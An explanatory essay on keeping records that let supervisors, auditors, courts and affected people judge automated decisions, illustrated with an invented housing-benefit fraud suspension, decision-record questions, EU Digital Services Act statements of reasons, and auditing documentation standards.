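# Making decisions legible for human oversight: the records and explanations that let others judge them

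## What makes a decision legible, and to whom?

Governments and companies make decisions about people who take no part in them, and someone else then has to judge whether those decisions were right. A decision is legible to the extent that someone who did not make it can understand and test it from what the decider recorded and explained. The person judging it, the overseer, may be a manager, an auditor, a regulator, a court or the person affected. Software has made decisions harder to judge, mostly by splitting them up. For example, a program produces a number, a manager chose the cut-off a year ago, and an employee clicks to confirm, so no one person can explain the whole decision from memory.

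The demand itself is old. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping in Norman England, where William I made property holders render a count of what they possessed. The direction has since reversed, and authorities now account to citizens. (The political scientist James C. Scott used "legibility" in the older direction, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), for what a state gains when it imposes surnames, maps and standard measures so that officials can read a population.)

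An invented case will be the example throughout. A benefits office pays a woman's housing costs. A fraud model, a program that estimates from past cases how likely a claim is to be fraudulent, scores her claim 0.82. This is above the office's threshold of 0.75, so the claim is flagged and goes to a caseworker. The caseworker confirms the flag, and the office suspends her payment.

Four people might want to read this decision: a supervisor before the payment stops, an auditor a year later, a judge, and the woman herself.

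### Four readers of one suspension

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify his or her conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, with possible consequences for the actor. The possibility of consequences, even if none follow, distinguishes accountability from simply providing information. Forums such as superiors, audit offices and courts ask for different information and apply different standards of good conduct, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

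If that is right, nobody can tell whether an account is good enough without knowing who will read it and what that reader can do about it.

The supervisor has perhaps ten minutes, and his main power is to stop the suspension. He needs the facts about the claim that raised the score, whatever the caseworker checked independently, and some idea of what happens to the tenant if the office is wrong. The history of how the office bought the model is useless to him. His review can count as accountability in Bovens's sense, though the fit is slightly awkward because Bovens treats accountability as retrospective and uses the broader word "control" to include steering conduct in advance. The caseworker has already given a confirmation, so the supervisor can ask for an account of it, and Bovens counts a forum's veto among the possible consequences. Even a flawless account is useless to the supervisor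 if it arrives after the rent falls due.

The auditor probably cares little about this one woman, whose claim is one of many in a sample. The auditor wants to know which version of the model ran, who set the threshold at 0.75 and why, and how many suspensions the office later reversed. Some of this information exists only across many cases. If caseworkers confirm 99 of every 100 flags, for example, even a well-written file on one case won't show it.

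The evidence the court needs depends on the legal system. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) works from English administrative law, where judges mostly review whether the process was proper rather than whether the decision was right. They ask whether the official considered the relevant facts, ignored the irrelevant ones, had accurate facts, and actually made the decision. An official may take advice but may not delegate the decision entirely. The court therefore needs evidence of what the caseworker did with the score, which even a detailed description of the model doesn't contain.

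The woman needs to know that the money will stop and when, what the office believes about her, which rule it applied, and whom to tell if the belief is false. Teaching material from The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, calls part of this a "responsibility explanation", which covers who is accountable at each stage and whom to contact for a human review. Cobbe and her co-authors doubt that people in her position want to learn how machine learning works, and expect them to care about the purposes and outcomes of the whole process. They also object that explanations centred on the model leave the work of understanding and challenging a decision to the person it affects.

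She is also a weaker forum than the other three, because she can ask questions and reach a judgement but can rarely impose anything on the office. Bovens has the same doubt about clients and citizens' groups generally. Her judgement has force only when she takes it to someone with power, such as a court. Her copy of the account therefore has to be plain enough for her to spot the false fact and exact enough for an adviser or a judge to act on.

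Giving all four readers everything can hide a decision as effectively as telling them nothing. Cobbe and colleagues distinguish "strategic opacity", where an organisation deliberately overwhelms the reader with information, from "inadvertent opacity", where it never thought about who would be reading. They ask for information that is relevant to the particular relationship, accurate (which for them includes complete and representative), proportionate, and comprehensible to the people who will receive it. They base this proposal on legal argument, without experimental evidence. The criteria also conflict with each other, so someone who works for the office has to choose what to leave out of the woman's letter. The obvious safeguard is to draw all the accounts from one set of records, so that the auditor can compare the letter with the file.

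There is a worry here that relativity makes legibility too cheap. If it depends on the reader, can the office declare success as soon as the reader stops asking? Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, has a definition that blocks the move. To explain something, on his view, is to communicate information that enables some presumed audience to reach a *justified* understanding of it. What counts as justified understanding varies with the audience's goals and capacities, so an explanation that satisfies an expert may defeat a layperson. But the feeling of having understood is not enough for anyone. The woman could read a courteous letter, feel that she now sees what happened, and be wrong about why her payment stopped. (A letter can persuade without making anything legible.)

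Lazar would also dispute limiting the readers to the supervisor, the auditor, the court and the claimant. He argues that those who hold power owe explanations to the whole political community, whose reasonably competent members must be able to determine that the powerful act legitimately and with proper authority. An office could satisfy all four readers in private and still owe the public an account of why it runs a fraud model on housing claims at all. He seems right about legitimacy, but the four readers are the ones with both the interest and the standing to test an individual suspension.

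### Transparency, explainability, auditability, contestability

People use several related terms interchangeably. The office could have any one of the properties these terms name and still leave its decision illegible.

In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) report definitions from a review for the European Parliament. Under these definitions, a system is transparent when people can access its internal workings (code, documentation, training data). It is explainable when explanations are available that carry meaning beyond those raw materials. If the benefits office published all its code, the woman would understand her case no better. Nobody would be obliged to read the code either, which is why Bovens does not equate transparency with accountability. An explainable model would help her more, but explainability in this sense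 is a property of the system, and parts of her case happened outside any system.

A decision is auditable if someone can reconstruct what was done, during or after the event, and legible if someone can understand and test it. Suppose the office's log, a time-ordered list of events, shows a score of 0.82, then a flag, then a confirmation forty seconds later. An auditor can reconstruct that sequence and still not know why the caseworker agreed, or whether forty seconds was enough to open the file. A clear letter with no records behind it also falls short of legibility, because a reader may understand it easily but have no way to check it.

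Contestability is the ability to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. Schmude et al. (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, distinguish it from explainability by purpose. Explanations help people understand a system, while contestability lets them challenge and appeal what it produced. Contestability also differs from what computer scientists call recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time. Recourse assumes the decision was right. If the woman has committed no fraud, advice on lowering her score is close to an insult. She needs to be able to find the mistaken fact or misapplied rule and appeal the decision.

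Brandes (2026), an independent researcher, points out in the paper *Record Sufficiency* that nobody can contest a rule or an input that the decider never recorded, but that even a good record doesn't create a right to contest or a procedure for doing so.

Brandes also describes what Bovens's forum does with an account: it seeks an explanation, tests the limits of what the decider claims, checks the account and questions it (the paper then derives ten questions that a record must answer). Testing the limits is the easiest of these to overlook. The office suspended a payment on suspicion. If another agency later reads "suspended: fraud model" on her file as a finding of fraud, it is relying on the decision for something it never established.

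### Explanation and justification

An explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons the decision is acceptable, whether or not those reasons produced it. Tajouri and colleagues build their framework on this difference, and the housing case shows why it matters to an overseer.

An office that stops a woman's housing payment might explain that the model scored her claim 0.82, that the threshold was 0.75, and that the caseworker confirmed the result. All of this is true, but she can fairly ask what entitles the office to stop her payment because of a number. To answer her, the office has to cite a rule that permits suspension on suspicion, and facts about her claim that meet the rule.

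Conversely, a fact can justify a decision without explaining it. If the office discovers an undeclared lodger a month later, that might well justify a suspension, but it cannot explain this one, because nobody knew about the lodger when the caseworker pressed confirm. An office that writes the lodger into its account of the original decision is offering a post-hoc rationalisation, a reason supplied afterwards that was not a ground at the time.

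Bovens's actor has to both explain and justify. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that current approaches to explaining AI systems concentrate on describing the system, but contesting a decision requires transparency about its rationale. Theirs is a position paper with no measurements, but this point hardly needs them, because a person cannot claim that an office misapplied a rule without knowing which rule it was.

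Usage varies. Lazar, for instance, counts both an agent's motivating reasons and its justifying reasons as material for a "normative explanation", which he distinguishes from a causal one. The narrower vocabulary is more useful to an overseer because the two kinds of reason can differ. Evidence of fraud would justify the confirmation, for example, but the caseworker may have given it because the queue was long.

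### What the score leaves unexplained

Most research on explaining AI explains a model's output, which is different from a decision. In the housing case, the output is 0.82 and the decision is to suspend the payment. Tajouri and colleagues distinguish a recommendation, which suggests that someone should decide something, from a decision, which allocates resources and changes the state of affairs. By that definition, neither the model's output nor its comparison with 0.75 was a decision. The payment stopped because a person with authority confirmed the suspension.

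Their own worked example, a credit-scoring system, makes the gap visible. A bank's model estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and the bank refuses the loan if the estimate exceeds a threshold *t*. A common technique called SHAP breaks one estimate into contributions from each input. For an applicant with a low income, a stable job and two recent defaults, the sum runs:

0.4 (the model's average output) + 0.2 (income) + 0.3 (recent defaults) − 0.1 (job) = 0.8

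The bank refuses the loan. The sum gives a decent idea of why the estimate is 0.8, but it doesn't include the threshold *t*. If the bank had set *t* at 0.85, the applicant would have received the loan and the explanation would have been identical. Likewise, if the woman's office had set its threshold at 0.85, she would have kept her payment, and every statement about how the model reached 0.82 would still be true.

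One reasonable way to set a threshold like 0.75 is to weigh two kinds of error. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, *H* the harm of suspending an honest claimant, and *L* the loss from paying a fraudulent one. Suspending does less expected harm when (1 − *p*) × *H* is less than *p* × *L*, or equivalently when *p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*). A threshold of 0.75 then means that *H* = 3*L*, so the office regards wrongly stopping an honest person's payment as three times as bad as paying a fraudster. People can dispute that value judgement. Someone might think that the risk of eviction makes the ratio ten to one, which would raise the threshold to about 0.91 and leave this woman's payment in place.

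All of that assumes that the score is a real probability, so that about 82 of every 100 claims scoring 0.82 turn out to be fraudulent, but many scores only rank claims. It also assumes that somebody did the weighing. The threshold may instead have been set at 0.75 because that produced two hundred cases a week, which was as many as the fraud team could handle. The two explanations call for quite different justifications, and nobody can tell which is true by studying the model.

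The score also doesn't show what the caseworker did before confirming. The caseworker may have opened the file, telephoned the woman and found a real discrepancy, or may have clicked through without looking, and the score would be 0.82 either way. Cobbe and colleagues argue more generally that problems with automated decisions often start outside the model, in the purpose an organisation uses it for or the assumptions people made when designing and using it.

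The readers may therefore be holding different people to account. So many officials contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders struggle to tell who is accountable for which part, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A court can avoid this problem by treating the office as a single actor, but the supervisor has to know what this caseworker did this afternoon. The auditor, asking about the threshold, may be looking for a manager who left before the woman made her claim.

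## What must the record of one decision contain?

Organisations usually keep the inputs and outcome of a decision. In the housing case, the claim form is in a file, the score of 0.82 is on a server, and the payment system shows "suspended". Records tend to lack the step in between, where somebody applied a rule to the material and settled an open question. Without that step, a later reader can't tell what the office meant by "suspended".

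Brandes tries to work out what a record of the middle step has to contain. He calls the assertion that something should have a certain status a *claim*. (Here the claim is that the payment should stop, not the woman's own claim for housing costs.) The status that someone with authority then assigns is the *disposition*. A claim is *unsettled* if neither looking at the object nor mechanically applying an agreed rule would decide it. A decision record covers one disposition of one unsettled claim. If the woman's tenancy had simply ended, and the rules stopped payments on that day, the claim would have been settled and an ordinary log entry would be enough.

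One researcher proposed this in November 2026 and has tried it on synthetic records he wrote himself and on 25 real ones. Nobody has yet tested whether people judge decisions better with such a record than with an ordinary file. The case for it is therefore mostly an argument, which starts from what people do with records.

### Four uses and ten questions

On Brandes's definition, a record is sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record, and the items it cites, can do all of the following:

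- *explain* why the decider assigned the status;
- *bound* it, meaning work out what other people may rely on it for;
- *re-derive* it by applying the same rule to the same material, or see exactly why nobody can;
- *challenge* it.

One of the synthetic cases shows what bounding a decision involves. A marketing team wants to use a photograph on a campaign web page and in paid social media. The reviewers release it for the web page only, unaltered, in three countries for six months, because the licence and the model's consent cover nothing more. A colleague who later sees only the word "released" could easily put the photograph in an advertisement.

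A reader can't always re-derive a decision from its record, because many decisions involve somebody's judgement, which nobody can rerun like a calculation. Brandes accepts a record that identifies which part relied on judgement and so can't be repeated, because a reader who knows that a person exercised judgement is better placed than one who assumes a computation.

He draws ten questions from these uses. The table below gives two answers to each for the housing suspension, first in stock phrases and then in a form a reader could use. All the details, including rule 12, are invented.

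| Question | Stock record | Usable record | Uses lost without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What did someone assert, and who? | "Possible fraud." | The office should suspend this payment because the declared rent may be false. The fraud model (version 3.2) raised the case with a score of 0.82, against a threshold of 0.75. | explain, re-derive, challenge |
| 2. Why was the matter not already settled? | "Risk indicators present." | Two documents give different rents, and nobody has asked the tenant or the landlord why. | explain, bound |
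| 3. On what material did the decider act? | "All available information." | Tenancy agreement: £780 a month from 1 June 2026. Landlord's return: £640 a month for the year to 31 March 2026. The model's score and its inputs. | explain, re-derive, challenge |
| 4. Who or what decided? | "Fraud team." | Caseworker J. Marsh, who has authority to suspend a payment for up to 28 days. The score was advice. | explain, challenge |
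| 5. Under which rule, and how did the decider apply it? | "In line with regulations." | Rule 12: the office may suspend a payment if two documents give different rents for the same period. The rents differ by £140. | explain, re-derive, challenge |
| 6. What status resulted, and where and how long does it hold? | "Suspended." | No housing payment from 14 September to 11 October 2026. Her other benefits continue. | all four |
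| 7. What does the status not establish? | "Without prejudice." | That she committed fraud, that the declared rent is false, or that she owes money back. | bound |
| 8. What must stay true for the status to hold? | "No change of circumstances." | The difference between the rents remains unexplained. Once someone explains it, the suspension ends. | bound, challenge |
| 9. Can someone re-derive the decision, and which parts not? | "Yes." | Anyone can compare the documents with rule 12. Nobody can repeat the caseworker's judgement that the payment should stop before anyone telephoned. | re-derive |
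| 10. On what grounds and where can someone challenge it? | "Contact us if you disagree." | She can dispute either rent, or the use of rule 12, with the reviews desk (not the caseworker) by 11 October. | challenge |

The woman learns nothing about her own suspension from the stock record, even though every field is filled in and no entry is obviously false. Every entry would fit any suspension the office has ever made.

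When a model contributes to a decision, Brandes wants the record to list the model's output, such as a score, as evidence and to state separately which person decided to adopt it and under which rule.

The last column comes from what he calls a removal test, which identifies what the reader can no longer do when a record leaves one of the ten questions unanswered. If the reader can still do everything, the question doesn't belong on the list.

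Removing some entries from the record does narrow damage. If the record omits what the suspension doesn't establish, the woman can still understand the suspension and appeal, but another agency may treat her as a fraudster. Without the entry on re-derivation, a supervisor who reworks the decision and gets a different answer can't tell whether he has found a mistake or just disagrees with the caseworker's judgement. Without the last entry, she has grounds for a challenge but nowhere to take it.

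Other removals cost more. Without the rule, nobody can explain the suspension, repeat it or argue that it rests on a misreading. The entry on the decider matters for the explanation, and also because she may want to argue that this caseworker had no authority to stop a payment. Without the entry on what must stay true, a reader can't notice that the suspension has lapsed, and she loses one of her grounds. The status itself is the only answer that all four uses need. (Even the challenge needs it, since relying on a suspension after it has ended is something a person can object to.)

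The second question, why the matter was open, is perhaps the hardest to justify including. In the housing record, a reader could more or less work out the answer from the two rents listed under the material. Brandes replies that without it nobody can explain why a decision was needed, and that a recorded doubt or dissent helps readers judge how firmly to rely on the result. This is more convincing in another of his cases, where people labelling items for a dataset split two to one and a reviewer settled the label. Someone who saw only the accepted label would not know that the labellers had disagreed.

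Even if removing each question has the effect he describes, the test shows only that each one is necessary for these uses, and he acknowledges that it doesn't show the ten are enough. He also wrote the questions with his own record template, the Disposition Record Kernel, in mind, so the fit between the questions and the template isn't evidence for either.

Much of the list is older than the paper. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided an argument into a claim, the data for it, a warrant that licenses the step from data to claim, backing for the warrant, a qualifier, and conditions of rebuttal. Brandes maps his own questions onto these parts. In the housing case, the two rents are the data, rule 12 is the warrant, the authority behind the rule is the backing, the statement that nobody has found fraud is the qualifier, and a good explanation of the difference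 would be the rebuttal. The mapping has no obvious place for the suspension's end date or the desk that hears objections, both of which a suspension needs but an argument doesn't.

Software teams have a format that comes closer in practice, the architecture decision record. This short document gives the context of one significant design decision, the decision itself, its status and its consequences. It has no place for the authority or rule that settled the matter, the scope of the result, what the result doesn't establish, or a route of challenge. That makes sense for a team recording its own choice, which it can revisit at any time. The benefits office could still borrow the teams' practice of marking an old record "superseded" and keeping it when they change their minds. If the office lifted the suspension and overwrote the file, nobody could later explain to the woman's landlord why the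 September rent was late.

### A good record of a wrong decision

The usable record in the table documents a mistake. The caseworker saw a £140 difference in rent but didn't compare the dates. Rule 12 allows a suspension if two documents give different rents *for the same period*. The landlord's return ends on 31 March and the tenancy agreement starts on 1 June, so the rent may have gone up in between.

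With the usable record, a supervisor or the woman's adviser could find this mistake in a couple of minutes, and the adviser would also know where to send the objection. Neither could find it from the stock record of the same decision, however carefully they read it.

Brandes built a synthetic record of this kind to show the purpose of sufficiency. Clinical researchers register in advance which outcome a trial will measure. Under the rule in his example, a change to the main outcome after the trial has begun enrolling patients is "material" and needs review, unless it is clearly administrative. In the faulty version, the software applied this rule to a change made *before* the study started. The record lists an anticipated start date later than the change and shows that the software read that date but never compared it with the date of the change. It still gives the result as "material". Everything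 in the record is true, but a reader who applies the stated rule to the listed evidence will see that the result is wrong.

To make sense of this, Brandes separates four properties that people easily run together:

- *Conformance* is what software can check from the record alone, such as whether every required field is there and contains something.
- *Adequacy* is whether the answers are specific enough for the four uses. Only a reader can judge this.
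- *Fidelity* is whether what the record states about the decision is true.
- *Merits* are whether the decision was right.

A sufficient record has adequacy and fidelity. It needn't have merits, and the housing case shows why that is a sensible place to draw the line. An office that kept good records only of its correct decisions would be keeping them exactly where nobody needs them. (It would also have to know in advance which decisions were correct.)

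Conformance to a format guarantees little about what a record contains, but organisations will be tempted to stop there because it is easy to achieve. Brandes's format comes with a schema, a machine-readable specification of which fields a record must have and what type of content each takes. He reduced his three case records to the emptiest values that the schema permits. They still passed validation with all 19 of the fields that answer the ten questions empty, so they contained no rule, scope or route of challenge.

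He also made 164 variants of the three records, each with one defect. Schema validation rejected the 51 that lacked a required property but accepted the other 113, which had emptied fields, missing specialist fields or contradictions between fields. Three further checks caught those 113. These figures are weak measurements because he designed both the defects and the checks, and he warns against reading them as detection rates. The emptied record is better evidence, since one example is enough to show that a record can pass schema validation and still be useless.

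His own package contained a more embarrassing example. The format shipped with five example records, on subjects as different as a disputed label and the admission of a piece of software. All five pass all four checks, yet the text describing how to challenge the decision is identical in every one, because somebody generated the records from a template. Comparing the records reveals this, but checking each one separately would not. The benefits office could run the same comparison on its own files to find caseworkers who paste the same text into different records.

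No check of this sort can show that a record matches what happened. Brandes rewrote the dataset record to turn the dissenting vote into agreement and make the decision unanimous. The false version passes every check and reads well. Exposing the change requires evidence from outside the record, such as a log that the reviewer didn't write.

Timing is one part of fidelity that does affect how an office writes its records. The record has to give the decider's actual grounds, which in practice means writing it when the decision is issued. A later account may be accurate, but a reader can't tell it from a rationalisation. Brandes's checks flag any record made more than 24 hours after its decision. For decisions made by AI systems, Seck (2026) goes further in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*. He wants the software to produce the record as it reasons, so that nobody has to assemble one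 from logs. His test on 11 cases measured whether the system reached the right answer and sent doubtful cases to a person, but not whether anyone could use the resulting records.

### Billions of statements of reasons

The European Union's Digital Services Act offers a stricter test of the ten questions because Brandes didn't design its format. Article 17 requires online platforms to give users a "clear and specific" statement whenever they restrict a user's content or account. The statement must cover the restriction, the facts relied on, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, why the content falls under it, and how to seek redress. Platforms also submit a version without personal data to a public European Commission database, which listed more than 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026.

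Brandes sorted the 35 fields of the database's schema under his ten questions. He had seen the schema before he wrote the questions, so the two aren't fully independent. He then drew one real statement from each of 25 platforms; 23 of the statements came from a single day. A language model graded what each statement contained, and Brandes checked the grades. No independent human coder has repeated the exercise.

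| Question | Room for an answer in the schema | Full answers in 25 statements | Full answers, stricter reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assertion | partial | 7 | 1 |
| 2. Why unsettled | none | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Material | full | 7 | 1 |
| 4. Decider | full | 25 | 25 |
| 5. Rule and its application | full | 7 | 1 |
| 6. Status and scope | full | 25 | 25 |
| 7. What it doesn't establish | partial | 0 | 0 |
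| 8. What must stay true | none | 1 | 0 |
| 9. Re-derivation | none | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Route of challenge | none | 0 | 0 |

The schema therefore has room for full answers to four of the questions and partial answers to two, but no room for answers to the other four. Platforms could have used the free-text fields to fill those gaps, but they almost never did. One platform described a user as "suspected" of posting prohibited content, which signals some doubt, and another told a host that updating some registration details would lift the restriction.

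The fifth question is more troubling because the schema provides space for the answer. The European Commission's *API and Schema* requires a platform that acts under its own terms to explain why the content breaks them, in up to 2,000 characters, and to describe the facts it relied on, in up to 5,000. Yet 18 of the 25 statements included no free-text explanation of why the item fell under the rule. Most of the 18 restated the ground or the category, described the process, or named no rule.

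On a stricter reading the number is 24. The two readings differ over statements such as one that rejects a photograph for a "Photo Quality Issue". Under Brandes's written protocol, this counts as a reason because it identifies a feature of the item. Under the stricter reading, which he adopted partway through and reports alongside the first, only a fact about the particular item counts. Only one platform gave such a fact, when it removed a browser extension for requesting two named permissions that the extension didn't use. The choice of reading changes the figure a good deal but hardly affects the conclusion. Brandes had written beforehand that he expected most statements to answer this question fully, and he was wrong under both readings.

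Some platforms fill in required fields even when they have no information to enter. One entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. A check for empty fields would accept this entry. Another platform admitted that it had copied the date of the decision into the field for the date of the content so that the upload would go through.

Twenty-five statements out of 4.7 billion are too few to support any estimate, but larger studies suggest the same. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023 and found that platforms based 99.8% of them on their own terms of service and 0.2% on illegality. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) reports that the same study found the free text often formulaic, and cites another in which nearly half of the platforms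 supplied nothing meaningful beyond the mandatory category. *Big data, small answers* (Groesch, Birrer and colleagues, 2025) used 3.52 billion statements from major social media platforms. It concludes that the database lacks key data for scrutinising decisions and attributes part of the problem to the database's design.

Ranucci and colleagues make a fair case that the schema is partly at fault, not just the platforms. Each statement needs one of seventeen categories, and one of these is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Any breach of a platform's rule on, say, unsafe products also violates its terms, so both categories are accurate and the platform has no rule for choosing between them. Ranucci and colleagues also ran a language model over the terms of 31 services, and it assigned the catch-all category more often than any other. That result is weak, because the model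 agreed poorly with the one person who checked a sample, and they rely more on the overlap visible in the schema. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes a similar problem. Platforms had no dedicated field for actions against an account, so they had to file those cases under "other" and explain them in free text.

Kaushal and colleagues noted in early 2024 that the schema has no field for redress, although Article 17 requires that information. Brandes points out that the duty concerns the statement sent to the user, and that the Commission's documentation for the public database leaves this item out. The user's own copy may well contain it, though neither he nor Kaushal and colleagues examined those copies. So one decision can have two records, only one of which allows a challenge. That is tolerable so long as the person affected gets the fuller one.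 A benefits office that published anonymised suspensions could reasonably leave the reviews desk's telephone number out of the public version, but it shouldn't use the same template for the woman's letter, because she would need the number to challenge her suspension.

### Adequate for which reader?

Brandes leaves adequacy to "a reader" without specifying which reader. American auditors have had a more definite test since 2004. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit public companies in the United States, sets out this test in *AS 1215*. The audit file must contain enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work to understand what the audit team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. That auditor must also be able to determine who did the work, who reviewed it, and when.

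The Board took the idea from government auditing, where reviewers had long assessed audits in which they took no part. It explains in the background to PCAOB's *AS 1215* that its own inspectors would now be in the same position. Some commenters wanted to define the outsider as a senior partner with many years of experience, because they thought nobody else could follow all the work. The Board chose someone with a reasonable understanding of auditing who has studied the company's industry and the accounting issues relevant to it. This choice matters because the writer has to explain less to a more expert reader, and almost any file would pass if the reader were expert enough.

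For the housing suspension, a comparable reader would be an experienced caseworker from another town. From the stock record, she could tell only that a fraud team had suspended something. The usable record would let her reconstruct the whole decision and probably spot the problem with the dates. This test is easy enough to run on a sample of files every month.

The auditors' test is meant for colleagues, though. An experienced caseworker knows what rule 12 is for and that a suspension isn't a finding of fraud, so a record could satisfy her and still confuse the tenant. The test also checks whether the outsider can understand the work, and has nothing like Brandes's tenth question, about where to take a challenge. An office that adopted it would still need to try the letter on somebody who has never worked there.

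The Board's rules on inconvenient evidence are stricter than the ten questions. Auditors must keep significant information that contradicts their final conclusion, along with a record of how they dealt with it, and a team member who disagrees with the conclusion should document the disagreement. Auditors may leave out an apparent contradiction if it rested on a mistake or incomplete information. Suppose the woman's file also held two years of rent receipts that matched everything she had declared. Under Brandes's questions, the receipts would enter the record if the caseworker honestly listed what he considered, or mentioned them as a reason for doubt. A rule like the Board's would explicitly require him to record them because they count against the suspension.

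The Board also holds that a missing record of an important procedure casts doubt on whether anyone carried it out. An early draft formally presumed that undocumented work had never been done, though the auditor could try to rebut this. After objections about how courts might use the presumption, the Board dropped that wording, but it still demands persuasive other evidence and doesn't accept an oral explanation on its own. Under the same standard, a caseworker who insisted a year later that he had telephoned the landlord would need other evidence of the call. He could add a note to the file, but it would have to show the date he added it, his name and his reason.

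These rules have governed real audits for two decades, so they have had more practical use than anything in Brandes's paper, though that isn't quite evidence that they work. The Board believed that fuller documentation would improve audits and make inspections more effective. It supported this belief with reasoning and consultation but did not measure either effect.

Auditors complained that they would have to write down every conversation. The Board answered that they needn't, and that the amount of detail should depend on factors such as the risk of a material error, the importance of the evidence and how much judgement the work involved. The same approach would suit an office with hundreds of flagged claims. A few lines are enough where two documents plainly conflict over the same month's rent. The caseworker should write more when he stops someone's rent on his own judgement before anyone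 has telephoned the tenant, because no reader can reconstruct that judgement from the documents.

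## What must be kept about the process behind a decision?

Suppose the caseworker had compared the dates properly, and the two documents did give different rents for the same month. The record of the woman's suspension would then be true and specific, and rule 12 would permit the result. The decision could still be bad because of something that happened before she made her claim.

Her record would give the 0.75 threshold correctly even if the office had chosen it only to suit the fraud team's workload. It would also be correct about the landlord's return even if the law that lets the office collect these returns allowed it to use them only for setting benefit rates, not for checking anyone for fraud.

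Unrepresentative data are harder to spot. A fraud model learns from past claims that somebody has labelled fraudulent or honest. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 claims, 2% of them fraudulent. Investigators checked 5,000 claims in the east and only 500 in the west, so they found 100 frauds in the east and 10 in the west. If the developers labelled every uninvestigated claim honest, their data show a fraud rate of 1% in the east and 0.1% in the west. A model trained on those data will treat an eastern address as a strong sign of fraud, although the true rate is the same in both districts. If the woman lives in the east, this may be why she scored 0.82.

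Reading more case files wouldn't expose these faults, because every file would look equally sound. An overseer needs records of how the office came to have this model and threshold, and of how its staff use them.

Cobbe and colleagues call a decision process *reviewable* if the organisation keeps enough records at each stage for others to assess it. They divide the process into four stages, and for each they ask for technical records of the software and organisational records of what people did. They base the approach on English administrative law. Under that law, a judge who wants to know whether an irrelevant factor influenced a suspension can look at which factors the designers selected, what data they trained the model on, and what inputs it received in that case, mostly without learning how the model works inside.

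The table adapts their framework to the housing office.

| Stage | Technical records | Organisational records | What an overseer can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Specification, acceptance tests, versions of bought components | Purpose, legal advice, objections and replies, impact assessment, who authorised the system | Was the office entitled to do this, and did the person who approved it know the risks? |
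| Model building | Source and version of the data, chosen inputs, training settings, test results | Who chose the data and the measure of success, what they rejected, who approved the model | Does the model suit these claimants? |
| Decision-making | Inputs, output, model version, threshold in force, what the screen displayed | Staff training and instructions, what the reviewer checked and why he agreed, what followed | What happened in this case, and did a person decide it? |
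| Investigation | Audit tests, corrections to the software, who opened the records | Why an audit began, what it found, who had to respond, what the office disclosed | Had anyone found this fault before, and what did they do? |

Organisational records are often missing because the people responsible don't think to keep them, which Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity". Partial records can also mislead an investigator. An office that logs only its software, for instance, will tend to look for the fault there.

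The framework combines legal argument with a survey of existing documentation methods, and the paper doesn't test it on a working system. The framework leaves each organisation to choose what to keep, partly because recording everything would put claimants' privacy at risk.

### Commissioning and building the model

The most useful commissioning record may be a short memo that states what the fraud model is for, what it replaces, which legal power the office relies on and who approved it. With that memo, a judge can check the model's purpose against the law, and an auditor can find out why a manager chose 0.75 even if that manager has left.

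Impact assessments, in which an organisation works out in advance whom a system might harm, need similarly detailed records. Cobbe and colleagues suggest recording who carried out the assessment, whether they took advice, what the organisation changed as a result, and when it plans to review the assessment. An assessment that changed nothing can still be genuine, but the record should show which risks the organisation accepted and who accepted them.

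Keeping objections takes deliberate effort, because people have little use for them once a project goes ahead. If a lawyer warned that the office couldn't use landlords' returns this way, the approval file should contain the warning and the reply. It should also contain the question the office asked the lawyer, since nobody can tell what a legal opinion covers without knowing what the lawyer was asked.

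For model building, Cobbe and colleagues point to two standard documents. A *datasheet* explains why a dataset was assembled, what it contains, how it was collected, cleaned and labelled, what it may be used for, how it is shared and who maintains it. A *model card* describes a trained model, including its intended use, the data behind it, its limits, and its test results for different groups of people.

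In the housing case the datasheet would be the more valuable of the two, because an honest answer about collection would show that investigators had spent most of their time in the east. The test results might still look excellent, since developers often test a model on cases held back from the same data, where most of the known frauds are also eastern. But whoever collected the data often works for a different organisation from the developers and can't answer the later questions about cleaning and use, so somebody else has to finish the datasheet.

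Developers also need to record any proxy they used for the outcome they cared about. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of using students' grade averages as a proxy for their success. A housing office might use "payment suspended" as a proxy for "fraud", and its model would then learn to predict when caseworkers suspend payments.

The choice of fairness test can matter as much as the result. Critics said an American model for predicting reoffending was racially biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated black people medium or high risk more than twice as often as white people. The developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both descriptions were accurate, and Cobbe and colleagues note that in practice no model can satisfy both standards at once. An overseer learns very little from a file that records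 only that the model passed a fairness test. The file has to include which standard the developers used, who chose it and, ideally, how the model did on the other one.

### What did the reviewer do at 14:02?

Suppose the log of the woman's case has one more line, "approved by J. Smith, 14:02", from just before the payment stopped. Smith is the supervisor. The line shows only that somebody using Smith's account pressed a button at 14:02, though it looks like a second opinion on the caseworker's decision.

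Like the caseworker's forty-second confirmation, the line doesn't show whether Smith compared the two documents, read a three-line summary that left out the tenancy's start date, or approved forty cases together.

Cobbe and colleagues insist on records of "what actually occurs", because everyday practice tends to drift away from written procedure. The office's manual may require supervisors to read the whole file, but that doesn't show that they do. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, similarly distinguish between records *about* a system, such as manuals and specifications, and records *from* it, which show how it worked in use. They also separate what software can record automatically, such as Smith's approval of the suspension, from what a person has to write down, such as his reason for approving it.

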